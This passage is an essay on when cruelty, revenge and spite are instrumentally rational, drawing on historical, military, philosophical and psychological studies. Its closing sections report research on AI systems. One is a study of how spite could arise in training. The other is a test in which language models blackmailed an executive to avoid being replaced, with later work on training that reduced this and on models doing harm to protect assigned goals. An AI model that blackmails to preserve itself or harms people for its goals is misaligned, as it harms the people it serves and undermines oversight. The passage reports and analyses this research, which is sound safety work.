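Another proof will replace cruelty only if it shows the same quality to the same people and is as hard to fake. A king who wants foreign rulers to believe that he will defend a border can build a fortress there. This is better proof than torturing a captive who can't fight back, because a callous king gives up almost nothing by doing that, which makes it weak evidence that he would risk a war. But if he wants his subjects to believe that he is willing to torture them, a fortress won't show this. Torturing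 someone is very good evidence of that willingness, and any substitute would have to show that he has few scruples. Greater intelligence should therefore do more to end cruelty meant to prove loyalty or resolve than cruelty meant to prove ruthlessness.

### Outbidding one another

When people use cruelty to prove their loyalty, competition can make them crueler. Suppose a revolutionary committee has ten judges and every month dismisses the one who seems least committed. If the usual sentence is five lashes, a nervous judge has a reason to order six. The others notice and order seven. Each judge might privately prefer two lashes, and all ten would be just as safe if they agreed to stop at two, since the committee would still dismiss one each month. But a judge who proposed a limit would look the least committed.

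In July 1937, during Stalin's Great Terror, the Soviet leadership gave the regions quotas totalling about 76,000 people to shoot and 193,000 to imprison. Regional officials asked for larger quotas, and the leadership usually agreed. By the end of the operation the police had shot about 387,000 people. Some officials may have believed that they were surrounded by enemies, a belief Stalin clearly encouraged, but an official who asked for a smaller quota also risked looking like an enemy himself. Asking for more gave little protection, because so many others were doing it, and the police later shot several of the keenest officials.

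A more intelligent judge or official wouldn't necessarily behave better. He might see that the competition was pointless for the group and still be right that leniency would endanger him. A remedy would have to change what others can observe. If the judges voted on sentences by secret ballot, no one could gain a reputation for loyalty by being harsh, and those who wanted only the reputation would have no reason to order extra lashes. But the leaders may not want such a remedy if they benefit from subordinates who fear one another.

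### Bombs in Vietnam

Governments fighting rebels often hurt civilians to frighten them away from the rebels. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas calls this violence selective if soldiers choose each victim because they suspect that person, and indiscriminate if they choose victims by a shared feature, such as living in a certain village.

The fear of death deters someone from helping rebels only if helping them makes death more likely. Suppose the army kills 20 per cent of the villagers who help the rebels and 2 per cent of those who don't. A villager cuts his risk by 18 percentage points by staying out of the war. If the army instead bombs the village and kills 10 per cent of both groups, staying out gains him nothing, however horrible the bombs are. If the rebels have tunnels and lose only 8 per cent, joining them makes him safer. Stigler noted that convicting innocent people encourages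 crime for the same reason.

Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, tested this reasoning with American military records from 1969. The military used questionnaires regularly filled in by American officers to rate each South Vietnamese hamlet on a five-point scale, from full government control to full control by the communist Viet Cong. The researchers compared these ratings for more than 10,000 hamlets with separate records of where pilots had dropped their bombs. They counted a hamlet as bombed if at least one raid targeted a point within two kilometres of its centre.

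Among hamlets that the Viet Cong fully controlled in July, 74 per cent of those bombed in September were still fully under its control in December, compared with 51 per cent of those not bombed. Among hamlets that started under either side's partial control, the Viet Cong also did better in those that were bombed. But the Americans mostly bombed places where the Viet Cong was strong, so it might have held on to them anyway.

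Kocher and colleagues tried to exclude this explanation by adjusting for Viet Cong strength in the surrounding district and by matching bombed hamlets with similar ones that the Americans hadn't bombed. In the matched comparison, bombing raised the chance that a hamlet fully under Viet Cong control would stay that way by about 13 percentage points.

They also used control in July and August to predict which hamlets would be bombed in September, and checked whether the predicted bombing led to Viet Cong gains by December. This works only if, after accounting for control in September, control in July and August had no connection with control in December apart from the bombing. That is doubtful, because one month's rating is a rough guess and older ratings add information about who was really in charge. The method also implies that one extra raid moved a hamlet about 1.4 points towards the Viet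 Cong on the five-point scale, although most bombed hamlets didn't move at all. The matched comparison is more believable, but it can't adjust for ground fighting, which the researchers couldn't measure.

Later work by Dell and Querubin supports the main conclusion with a better design. The Americans chose targets using an algorithm that rounded each hamlet's security score, so hamlets with nearly identical scores could fall on different sides of a threshold and face different amounts of bombing. Bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity and weakened local government. Dell and Querubin also compared neighbouring regions where American forces had followed different strategies. Overwhelming firepower seems to have led to more attacks and worse attitudes towards the Americans than efforts to win people over.

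### Shells in Chechnya

In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, Lyall (2009) found the opposite effect in Chechnya, where Russia was fighting separatist rebels. He studied 159 artillery strikes on or near villages and towns between 2000 and 2005, which killed at least 265 people. The strikes were close to random. One base fired 71 per cent of them, following a military doctrine of firing at unpredictable times and places to make it dangerous for rebels to move around. Many of the rest came from a base whose soldiers were often drunk.

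Lyall matched each shelled village with a similar one that the Russians hadn't shelled, and counted rebel attacks in the 90 days before and after the shelling. Attacks fell from an average of 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled villages and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. The shelling therefore seems to have prevented about half an attack per strike, or 24 per cent. Attacks fell about as much in villages near the shelled ones as in villages near the unshelled ones, so the rebels hadn't just moved next door.

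This result is hard to dismiss, because the drunken gunners weren't choosing villages where the rebels were already losing. But it covers only 90 days. A young man who wanted revenge for his family might have waited a year, or joined fighters on the other side of the country, and Lyall would have missed him. Lyall warns against drawing conclusions about who wins wars, and notes that the Russians never tried a milder strategy, which might have reduced attacks more.

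The two studies also measured different things. Kocher and colleagues point out that rebels may attack less in a village because they have lost it or because they control it completely, so fewer attacks needn't mean weaker rebels. They also suggest that villagers could influence the rebels more easily in Chechnya than in Vietnam. Most Chechen groups were small and local, and villagers who blamed them for the shelling could press them to stop. A Vietnamese farmer had little hope of persuading the Viet Cong, a disciplined national organisation with support from North Vietnam. If that is right, punishing a whole village can work when the villagers can restrain the rebels, but otherwise it only gives the villagers a reason to seek the rebels' protection.

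According to Siroky and Dzutsati, scholars and strategists generally agree that selective violence works better. That agreement rests partly on weaker evidence than these two studies, because governments often turn to massacres when they are already losing, which makes massacres look like a cause of defeat. Lyall gives an example of how a single case can mislead. After German troops destroyed the Russian village of Liakhovo during the Second World War, the number of partisan bands in the area rose from 39 to 74. Existing bands had split in half because the Germans had made it too dangerous to gather in large groups, but the increase could be mistaken for evidence that the cruelty had created new partisans.

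Neither the bombing nor the shelling was mainly meant to send a message. American planes dropped leaflets in some areas warning villagers to leave before the next raid, but Kocher and colleagues found no direct evidence that terror was the general policy in South Vietnam. A clearer threat might frighten people more, but it would still fail if the villagers couldn't make themselves safer by obeying it.

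### Which cruelty would better evidence end?

A ruler who only wants less theft has good reason to replace a few spectacular punishments with more watchmen and milder, more certain penalties. Her belief in severity is probably mistaken. If she can't afford the watchmen, she might keep some harsh punishments, but she should expect them to prevent much less theft than they would by Becker's arithmetic.

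A politician who promises longer sentences may not be mistaken about their effect on crime, because he may be trying to impress voters. If they want proof that he is tough on crime, the promise can win him an election even if longer sentences don't prevent any crime. Evidence about deterrence would change his behaviour only if it changed what voters admired, and many of them want criminals to get what they deserve whether or not punishment deters anyone. Similarly, a general can win promotion by bombing villages even while his side is losing the war.

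Bombing civilians to defeat an organisation like the Viet Cong also seems a mistake, and commanders who cared only about winning should have stopped. But Lyall's results would give a ruthless commander in Chechnya a reason to continue, at least for the next 90 days. Lyall admits that this makes things harder for human-rights campaigners, whose most persuasive argument has been that such violence doesn't work.

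Selective terror is the kind of conspicuous cruelty most likely to continue if the people using it had better evidence. Armies often attack whole villages because they don't know who is helping the rebels, so better intelligence would let them hurt fewer people and frighten the rest more effectively. A government that could identify every dissident might also find that taking away their jobs was enough, and would need public executions only for people whom no lesser threat would deter.

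## Can it be rational to want revenge?

If Alice only wants money, she has no reason to spend $500 to destroy Bob's $10,000 once he has refused to pay her. She could sign a contract that commits her in advance to doing so, but she wouldn't need one if his refusal would make her angry enough to spend the $500 gladly.

An angry Alice wants Bob to suffer for its own sake, so her motive is intrinsic. But the motive is also useful to her, because it makes her threats believable. If she tried to get rid of desires that did her no good, she might decide to keep this one.

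### Anger instead of a contract

Pride can bind a bargainer as firmly as the contracts that Schelling suggested. In *How the Mind Works*, Pinker (1997) describes a buyer who values a car at $20,000 but publicly bets $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. A dealer who can still make a profit at that price has to accept it. If everyone knows that a buyer is too proud to break his word, he gets the same price without a bet, just by announcing his limit.

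Anger can make a threat credible in the same way. Pinker quotes Schelling's remark that a man who threatens to stab himself unless you give him $10 is more likely to get it "if his eyes are bloodshot". In most of his work, though, Schelling assumed that people could commit themselves to carrying out their threats. *Credible Threats* (2025) tries to explain how, by deriving the threats' credibility from anger and frustration.

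The economist Robert Frank developed this idea into a general theory of the emotions in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). *Virtue is a grace* (Ridley, 1996) retells Frank's example of a farmer whose neighbour lets cattle stray into the wheat. A lawsuit would cost more than the wheat is worth, so a coolly rational farmer wouldn't sue, and a neighbour who knew this could leave the gate open. If the farmer is known to be hot-tempered enough to sue anyway, the neighbour has a reason to shut it.

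Frank claimed that a vengeful temper can benefit a person on the whole, even if some of the acts it leads to are disastrous. He began the book with one such act, in which some Hatfields massacred some McCoys and only provoked revenge on the Hatfields. His earlier paper, *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), modelled tastes that are valuable because they bind people to acts that will later seem unattractive.

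### How much spite does Alice need?

Suppose that Alice values each dollar Bob loses at 5 cents. Ruining him is then worth $500 to her, which is exactly what pressing the button costs, so she loses nothing on balance by pressing it after he refuses. If she values his losses slightly more, she will press it, and Bob has a reason to take her threat seriously.

But if she values Bob's losses too highly, the threat stops working. Once Bob has paid her $1,000, he has $9,000 left. If she values each dollar he loses at more than about 5.6 cents, destroying that $9,000 is worth more than $500 to her. She would then ruin him whether or not he paid, so he has no reason to pay.

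| What Alice wants besides money | If Bob refuses | If Bob pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | leaves him alone | leaves him alone |
| Bob's losses, at 5.3 cents per dollar | ruins him | leaves him alone |
| Bob's losses, at 10 cents per dollar | ruins him | ruins him |
| Bob's losses if he has refused, at 10 cents per dollar | ruins him | leaves him alone |

General spite therefore helps Alice only within a very narrow range, and even there it isn't much use. At 5.3 cents, if Bob pays, she spares him only because he has too little left to be worth ruining. Giving $600 to his sister would protect him just as well.

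The range also depends on the victim. If Bob is certain to retaliate, so that attacking him costs Alice $2,500, the range is about 22.7 to 25 cents. If Alice were spiteful enough to frighten this Bob, she would be far too spiteful to extort money from a Bob who couldn't fight back.

A wish to hurt only those who refuse has no such upper limit. Alice could value each dollar Bob loses after refusing as much as a dollar of her own, and he would still be safe if he paid. Conditional vengefulness is therefore much more useful in bargaining than general cruelty.

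But if Alice treats ruining Bob as a windfall, then above 15 cents she gains more from his refusal than from his $1,000, and she may start demanding sums he can't pay. To avoid this, she has to want revenge if Bob refuses without wanting him to refuse, just as people can want a drink when they're thirsty without wanting to become thirsty.

Vengefulness can also protect victims. If Bob only wanted money, he would never press his own button after Alice had ruined him, because pressing it would cost him another $1,000. But it would also make Alice lose $2,000, so he would press it if each dollar she lost were worth more than 50 cents to him. If Alice knew he would press it, she might leave him alone, and neither of them would suffer.

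### Must a useful disposition lead to rational acts?

Suppose instead that Alice has trained herself to carry out her threats but still wants nothing except money. Bob refuses. Pressing the button will cost her $500 and gain her nothing, but the disposition that makes her press it has been profitable. David Gauthier once thought that this made such an act rational. On his view, a disposition is rational if a person can expect her life to go best by having it, and an act is rational if it comes from a rational disposition.

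Gauthier was mainly interested in promises. If people can see that someone will break his word whenever he gains by it, they will leave him out of agreements that would have benefited him. He is better off being trustworthy, and Gauthier concluded that it is rational for him to keep a promise even when he would gain by breaking it.

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit tests Gauthier's original view with a case about threats. Two people live on a desert island and can't hide their intentions from each other. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and regularly threatens to explode a bomb to make the other his slave. The other can stay free only by becoming a threat-ignorer. One day the threat-fulfiller has a lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's view, it would be rational for the threat-ignorer to refuse, although he knows that they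 will both die.

Gauthier accepted this at first, but later said that nobody needs to stick to a disposition that has turned out to make his life worse. Parfit then changed the story so that ignoring threats had once saved the man's life, which means the disposition has been good for him overall. A rescue party has also just landed, so he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. On Gauthier's revised view, it is still rational for him to refuse and die. Parfit grants that loyalty to a past commitment has some appeal when it means keeping promises, but thinks it makes little sense with threats.

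In another of Parfit's cases, a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats are now useless. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but it is very hard to believe that burning the manuscripts was rational too, even if the insanity that caused it saved his children.

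Gauthier also defended nuclear retaliation. He thought that if it is rational to intend to retaliate, because the intention may prevent an attack, it must also be rational to retaliate after an attack. David Lewis denied this, and Parfit supports him. The intention deters the enemy, and the retaliation is only an unwelcome side effect. A government can therefore have good reason to form the intention but no good reason to act on it.

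Believing that retaliation is rational might still be useful, if nobody could sincerely intend to retaliate without that belief. But a useful belief can be false. Parfit imagines a demon who rewards people for believing that nobody acts rationally without wearing a pink bow tie. These people would benefit from believing something false.

Parfit has the stronger argument, and Gauthier eventually gave up his position on threats. *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (MacIntosh 2013) reports that by 1994 Gauthier thought it rational to carry out an intention only if the agent still expects to end up better off than if she had never formed it. Someone who keeps a promise after getting the help she bargained for can meet this condition, but Alice doesn't, because she is about to spend $500 on ruining a man who has paid her nothing.

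### Changing what one wants

MacIntosh thinks Gauthier's later view has an odd result. Suppose the leader of a country wants as little harm as possible, and can discourage a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. On that view, she can't rationally intend to retaliate, because retaliation would add to the harm, even though intending it would make harm less likely.

According to MacIntosh, if making a sincere threat would serve a person's current aims, it is rational for her first to become someone who wants to retaliate. Retaliation would then serve her new aims. Many philosophers would call this bad faith, but MacIntosh argues that their view leads to contradictions.

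This proposal describes the vengeful Alice quite well. Unlike the man who burns his manuscripts, she gets what she wants when she ruins Bob, so she makes no mistake by the standards of instrumental rationality. *Emotions as strategic signals* argues that Frank's theory depends on a version of Gauthier's view and inherits its problems. That would be a serious objection if anger only made people act against their desires, but it is less serious if anger changes what they want, because they can then take revenge without following any special theory of rational action.

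Whether Alice was right to become vengeful depends on which desires we use to judge the change. If she only wanted money, becoming vengeful was a good investment as long as more than a third of her victims would pay. Suppose Bob has just refused to pay, and someone offers her a pill that would calm her down at once. The old Alice would have wanted her to take it and save the $500. The vengeful Alice has a reason not to take it, because that would let Bob get away with refusing. So instrumental rationality can lead an agent to acquire a desire for revenge, and then give the agent no reason to lose that desire when revenge becomes useless.

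Most people can't easily choose their desires. Evolution may have given them the desire for revenge without anyone deciding that it was worth having.

### How spite could evolve

Macé and colleagues cite evolutionary models by Possajennikov and by Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel in which selection favours spite in some games. One of these games is Chicken, in which two drivers drive towards each other. The more likely one driver is to keep going, the less the other gains by doing the same.

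Suppose one driver in a game of chicken would enjoy the other's losses so much that he would rather crash than swerve. An ordinary driver who can see this will swerve, so the spiteful driver wins without crashing. But two spiteful drivers will crash into each other, so this kind of spite benefits a driver most when it is rare.

The desire for revenge also has to be visible to deter anyone. If other drivers can't see that a driver is spiteful, his spite doesn't frighten them, and he still crashes. In models by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, selection doesn't favour wanting other people to do well or badly when they can't observe that preference.

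Someone who fakes anger can frighten people without suffering the losses that revenge can bring. Warsh (1989), in *How Selfish Are People*, explains that Frank's theory therefore requires emotions to be hard to fake. Pinker suggests that this is why anger shows in flushing, trembling and other reactions that people can't easily control, though he admits that the theory is unproven.

Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, is more doubtful, because many psychopaths look trustworthy. But some people can fake the signal without making it useless. Frank showed that honest people and cheats can coexist. This is because cheats do well while most people are honest, but as cheats become common, honest people have more reason to seek each other out.

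*Equilibrium Vengeance* (2002) models vengeance when people sometimes make mistakes and can't perfectly tell who is vengeful. In the long run, either vengeful and non-vengeful people both survive and gain from dealing with each other, or only the non-vengeful survive and those gains disappear. Evolution could therefore produce vengefulness without making it inevitable.

Spite can also spread even if it deters no one, when reproductive success depends on doing better than others. Suppose two animals have ten units of food each, and only the better-fed one will breed. If one uses a unit of its food to destroy three of the other's, it will have nine units to the other's seven, and so it will breed. If it had a hundred rivals, starving one of them would hardly help. Competition between groups may similarly have encouraged hostility towards outsiders.

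Macé and colleagues report that few people have a general wish to do serious harm to others, while people everywhere want to punish wrongdoers. One reason, going by Alice's arithmetic, may be that the threat of being hurt gives people a good reason not to cross someone only if he will leave them alone when they don't.

### Spite in AI training

Developers train an AI system by adjusting it until it scores well on some task. The system may develop goals that helped it score well, even if its developers never intended them. Macé and colleagues describe four ways this could produce spite.

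Spite could make a system's threats credible. If spite makes a system willing to suffer large losses in a conflict, and the others it trains alongside can tell how it will behave, they may give in to it. Training would then reward its spite for the same reason that extortion rewards Alice's.

Harming others could also raise a system's score directly. If developers keep only the highest scorer from each group, a system can win by lowering its rivals' scores, like an animal that destroys its rival's food.

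If developers train an AI system to imitate humans who retaliate even when they gain nothing, the system may come to want to retaliate too.

Finally, a system might apply a lesson too widely. It could learn to punish cheats in games where punishment deters cheating, and then keep punishing them in situations where punishment can't deter anyone.

Developers could reduce these pressures by judging systems on their own scores rather than their rank, and by removing spiteful behaviour from the examples systems imitate. They could also replace some zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. Macé and colleagues aren't confident that these measures would work on a system whose goals have already gone wrong in other ways, but think some may be cheap enough to be worth trying.

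They also consider whether removing spite could do harm. An AI that shares human values might get worse deals if its rivals know it isn't spiteful, just as Bob can ignore an Alice who only wants money. They expect this effect to be fairly small, because rivals may not know about the change or may already have committed themselves to a policy. Removing spite is also most likely to matter when developers have failed to give an AI the goals they intended, and in that case the AI that becomes easier to exploit doesn't share human values.

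The point about information is convincing only while AI systems can't see each other's motives. If they could inspect copies of one another, as Clifton has suggested, rivals would know exactly how spiteful an AI was. Removing its spite could then leave it worse off, unless it had another way to make its threats believable.

An AI without spite could still punish. Macé and colleagues want AI systems to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, but as a deterrent rather than from a desire to make the offender suffer. Developers would need tests that distinguish these motives, which is difficult when both lead to the same act.

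### Why revenge goes too far

A wish for revenge can become much stronger than deterrence requires. If Alice needs to value each dollar a refuser loses at 5 cents for her threat to be credible, valuing it at $5 makes the threat no less credible. The excess does harm only when someone refuses to pay, because she will then keep hurting him long after the cost to her exceeds anything she could hope to gain.

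The same problem could arise in training. Macé and colleagues give the example of a "grim trigger", a policy of punishing a single offence by never cooperating again. If the threat deters every offence during training, no system ever carries it out, so training never corrects its harshness. A simple wish to punish offenders may also be easier to learn than how to work out which punishments are worthwhile.

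Pinker uses Frank's example of the Falkland Islands, which Britain recaptured after Argentina seized them in 1982. Frank calculated that Britain could have given every islander a Scottish castle and a lifetime pension for what it spent on the war. Decades earlier, fighting for the islands might have protected the rest of the empire, but by 1982 almost none of it was left. The example shows how readily people will fight when the stakes are small, though it doesn't prove that the war was irrational, because fear of looking weak may still have given Britain some reason to fight.

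Anger doesn't always make conflict more likely, however. In the model in *Anger and Political Conflict Dynamics*, a group that becomes quicker to anger is more aggressive, but its attacks are weaker evidence of what it really wants. The other group can attribute an attack to temper rather than lasting hostility, so it reacts less aggressively.

### Would an agent that could bind itself still need anger?

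In *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, Fessler and Quintelier distinguish subjective commitment, which depends on what a person values, from objective commitment, which penalizes backing out or makes it impossible. A suicide bomber who acts out of outrage may falter at the last moment, but one who has recorded a video announcing his attack is more reliable because backing out would disgrace him and his family. Fessler and Quintelier argue that a strong enough objective commitment needs no emotion behind it and is also a more reliable signal to others.

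An agent that could easily make such commitments would need anger much less. Alice's contract with her lawyer could limit her to one press of the button, and release her from pressing it if Bob's money turned out to have been lost in the post, but an angry person may not keep to those limits.

Anger still has the advantage of needing no advance arrangement. Frank's farmer can't sign a contract for every wrong a neighbour might do him, but he can be angry about one he never foresaw. A very capable agent might manage without anger by adopting a general policy of retaliating whenever it would have been worth committing to retaliate beforehand. Macé and colleagues mention such policies for AI systems, but warn that training a system to follow them may be difficult.

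Foresight can sometimes replace emotion without any contract. As Collins explains, Frank thought people need emotions partly because of their tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs. A patient farmer with many neighbours might calmly sue the first one whose cattle strayed into his wheat, to discourage the rest. He would stop suing once lawsuits no longer protected his crop.

If Alice only wanted money, she would have no reason to become vengeful when she could use contracts instead. But if she were already vengeful, learning to write contracts would give her a better way to get paid, and she would still want to ruin anyone who didn't pay.

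## Are more intelligent people and AI systems less cruel?

If intelligence only helps people get what they already want, clever people should be about as cruel as everyone else. They should be less cruel if it also helps people correct the mistakes behind cruel motives. Psychologists have looked for a difference, but finding one wouldn't prove that intelligence caused it, because clever people also tend to be richer and have more to lose.

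Intelligence, education and reflection need separate evidence. An intelligence test measures how well someone solves problems, and a degree shows that they studied. Someone can have both a high score and a degree without ever having asked whether their aims are worth having.

### Are clever people less callous?

Psychologists call psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism the dark triad. Psychopaths lack remorse and are often impulsive, Machiavellians coolly manipulate people, and narcissists feel superior and want to dominate. All three groups care little about other people's interests, so studies of these traits are better evidence about indifference than about sadism.

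*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples with 10,313 people and found almost no link between intelligence and narcissism, Machiavellianism or psychopathy. The average correlations were between −0.05 and 0.03. These results don't support the idea that clever people exploit others more because they can get away with it, or the idea that less clever people do so because they can't succeed honestly. But the review left out prisoners, who tend to have lower intelligence scores and stronger dark traits, so it may have missed a link.

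*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) covered 143 studies and included offenders. Machiavellianism and narcissism again had almost no correlation with intelligence, and psychopathy had a correlation of −0.08. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 48 in 100 people of above-average intelligence have above-average psychopathy, compared with 52 in 100 of the rest. The impulsive and criminal side of psychopathy accounts for the link, while charm and manipulation have no connection with intelligence. So more intelligent people may have slightly more self-control without having more sympathy.

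Neither result is quite final. Michels pooled the original data from seven studies and found a correlation of −0.32 with psychopathy, though he trusts the much larger meta-analysis more. *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress* cites a newer meta-analysis by Stanek and Ones that did find a link between Machiavellianism and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

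Sadism may be more strongly linked to lower intelligence. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning, found a correlation of −0.24 between intelligence and sadism among 701 people. On the same assumption, about 42 in 100 people of above-average intelligence would still have above-average sadism scores, compared with 58 in 100 of the rest. The correlation comes from only one sample, and more intelligent people may be better at spotting which answers make them look bad.

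### Do thoughtful people punish less?

Psychologists use the term "need for cognition" for how much a person enjoys thinking hard. This trait is closer to reflection than an intelligence score is, though someone can love chess problems and never question his own values. In a 2004 study, the psychologist Michael Sargent found that people with a greater need for cognition were less supportive of harsh punishment. His explanation was that they more readily notice causes of crime outside the criminal, such as poverty or bad company. He discussed the study in Bates College's *Michael Sargent's research spotlighted on Hidden Brain* (2024).

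People who trust their intuition more seem to favor harsher punishment. In *Relationships Between Support for the Death Penalty and Cognitive Processing*, people who relied more on intuition were more likely to choose a death sentence.

But thinking harder doesn't make everyone more lenient. In *On being a mindful authoritarian*, Tam, Leung and Chiu (2008) found that among people who favoured obedience and social hierarchy, the more thoughtful were more punitive and more likely to blame crimes on the criminal's character. Among the rest, the more thoughtful were less punitive and more supportive of rehabilitation.

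One would expect this if people mostly use thought to develop the views they already have. A thoughtful person can look for the causes of a burglary in the burglar's childhood, or think of all the moments when the burglar could have turned back. But these studies compare people at only one time, so they can't show what would happen if an authoritarian spent ten years examining his beliefs.

### Do clever people cooperate because they are kinder?

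In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) studied whether intelligence helps people cooperate. They gave students an intelligence test and, without telling them why, put high scorers and low scorers into separate sessions. Pairs of students then played a game repeatedly. If both cooperated, each earned 48 points, and if both cheated, each earned 25. If only one cheated, the cheater earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12.

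After every round, there was a 75 per cent chance of another with the same partner, so there were three more rounds on average. A student who cheated a cooperator earned 2 more points in that round, but 23 fewer in each later round if the partner cheated from then on. Both groups cooperated about equally at first. By the end, the high scorers were cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time and the low scorers about 40 per cent.

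The high scorers don't seem to have been kinder. Proto and colleagues asked students whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, and the two groups gave similar answers. When the chance of another round was only 50 per cent, both groups cooperated little, except in one unusual session. When a partner cheated, the high scorers cheated back at least as often as the low scorers did. Their main advantage was consistency. Low scorers more often cheated a partner who had just cooperated, even though it cost them more later.

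In mixed sessions, where the students didn't know each other's scores, the high scorers didn't profit at the low scorers' expense. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that knowing the scores made things worse. More intelligent players trusted their partners less when they knew those partners were less able. In another game, where both players gained by coordinating but each preferred a different outcome, more intelligent players tried to force the one they wanted.

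None of these students was being cruel, but the results suggest how intelligence might affect instrumental cruelty. A clever landlord who needs his tenants' goodwill for years may treat them better than a stupid one would, but the difference may disappear if he plans to sell next month.

### The scores at Nuremberg

In 1945 the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave an intelligence test to the 21 leading Nazis on trial at Nuremberg. Their average score was about 128, compared with a population average of 100. Hermann Göring scored 138. Julius Streicher, who published a crude antisemitic newspaper, had the lowest score, 106.

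The officers who organised Nazi mass shootings were often highly educated. The Einsatzgruppen were SS and police units that followed the German army into eastern Europe and, with other forces, shot well over a million people, most of them Jews. Nine of the seventeen leading officers of Einsatzgruppe A held doctorates, and Otto Rasch, who commanded another unit, had two doctorates.

These men show that neither intelligence nor education prevents someone from taking part in mass murder, but not that intelligent people are more likely to take part, because governments tend to put able people in charge of ministries and banks, and the SS deliberately recruited graduates for its security service. To find a trend, we would need to know how many equally clever Germans refused such work, and what less clever men would have done in the same posts. The highest scorer at Nuremberg, the banker Hjalmar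 Schacht, was one of the three defendants the court acquitted.

Otto Ohlendorf, who had studied law and economics, testified that his unit killed about 90,000 people in a year. At his own trial, he said they shot children because the children of murdered parents would grow up to be a danger to Germany. He treated the murders as a means to security, and he used the killing of the parents as a reason to kill their children. The premise that Jewish families threatened Germany was false, and his education hadn't led him to reject it.

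Schooling seems to reduce ordinary crime. In *The Effect of Education on Crime* (2004), Lance Lochner and Enrico Moretti used changes in American school-leaving laws to separate the effect of schooling from existing differences between people who stay in school and people who leave. They found that more schooling led to fewer arrests and less imprisonment. But educated people also earn more and so lose more by going to prison, which can stop someone from getting into fights without making him care more about other people.

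### Has reasoning made people less violent?

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker argued that violence has declined over the centuries and that better reasoning is one of the causes, along with stronger governments, trade and other changes. In his view, if I want to persuade you not to hurt me, I can't just say that I matter more than you because I am me. I need a reason that you could also use, and that reason applies equally to my hurting you. Pinker thought that reasoning together pushes people toward rejecting violence, whatever they originally wanted.

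Pinker also relied on the Flynn effect, a rise in intelligence scores of about three points per decade during much of the twentieth century. Scores rose most in abstract reasoning, which he thought might help people to imagine themselves in someone else's position. He suggested that there had been a moral Flynn effect too.

The timing is a problem for this part of the argument. Murder rates in Europe had fallen greatly, and most states there had abolished judicial torture, long before anyone took an intelligence test. Scores then rose during the same decades as two world wars. Pinker could reply that literacy and public debate were improving people's reasoning before there were tests to measure it, which is plausible but hard to check. Peace and wealth may also have made better schooling possible.

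Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb dispute that war has declined. A few enormous wars cause a large share of all war deaths, and such wars are rare, so several decades without one could easily be luck. This objection doesn't apply to the decline in murder, because murder is far more common and its rate is therefore much easier to measure.

Pinker's argument is most convincing for cruelty, such as burning witches, that people had to defend in public with bad reasons. It also depends on the victims being able to answer back, or someone else answering for them. The number of animals in factory farms kept growing while intelligence scores rose.

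### AI models that blackmailed

Experiments on AI avoid some of the problems of studying people, since a researcher can run the same scene a thousand times and change one detail. But the effects of a model's ability are hard to separate from the effects of its training to avoid harm. Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, then train it further to be useful and to avoid harm. Newer models have usually had more of both kinds of training, so if a newer model does less harm, the reason may be the further training rather than its greater ability.

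In 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested models from several developers in the role of an email assistant at a fictional firm. The emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the assistant and was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose him. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of runs, but no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has done so in the test.

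The blackmail looks instrumental, a means to avoid replacement or to protect a goal that the researchers had assigned. It almost disappeared when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict over goals, although a sadistic assistant would still have had as much reason to torment the executive.

The drop to zero doesn't show that greater intelligence makes models less likely to blackmail, because additional training can also reduce harmful behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that changed only the additional training of one existing model, Claude Sonnet 4, so its basic ability came from the same earlier training in every case. Across three tests, including the blackmail test, the model behaved badly 22 per cent of the time. Training it on examples of assistants who resisted similar temptations reduced this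 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

Kutasov and colleagues think the older models were partly continuing a story. Their safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, so in an unfamiliar scene full of emails and secrets, they fell back on what an AI would do in the fiction they had learned from. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI in the scene was named Claude than when it had another name.

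A model with a perfect score may still behave badly in situations unlike the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenes resembling the test and hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in very different situations. Anthropic says its methods can't yet rule out a model choosing catastrophic actions on its own.

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied such choices more systematically in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They gave it many conflicts in which it could protect a goal only by doing harm. They also had it compare the goals with one another, and the harms with one another, to find out how important or severe it rated each. Slightly simplified, its choices followed the formula

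*M* = *a* + *bG* − *cH*

Here *M* is how strongly the model favours the harmful option, *G* is the importance of the goal, *H* is the severity of the harm, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. The ratings *G* and *H* explained more than half of the variation in *M* across conflicts that the researchers had held back.

A sadist would have a negative *c*, because worse harm would make the option more attractive, and someone indifferent to harm would have a *c* of zero. This model's *c* was positive, so its choices resemble those of someone who dislikes doing harm but will do it for a goal that is important enough.

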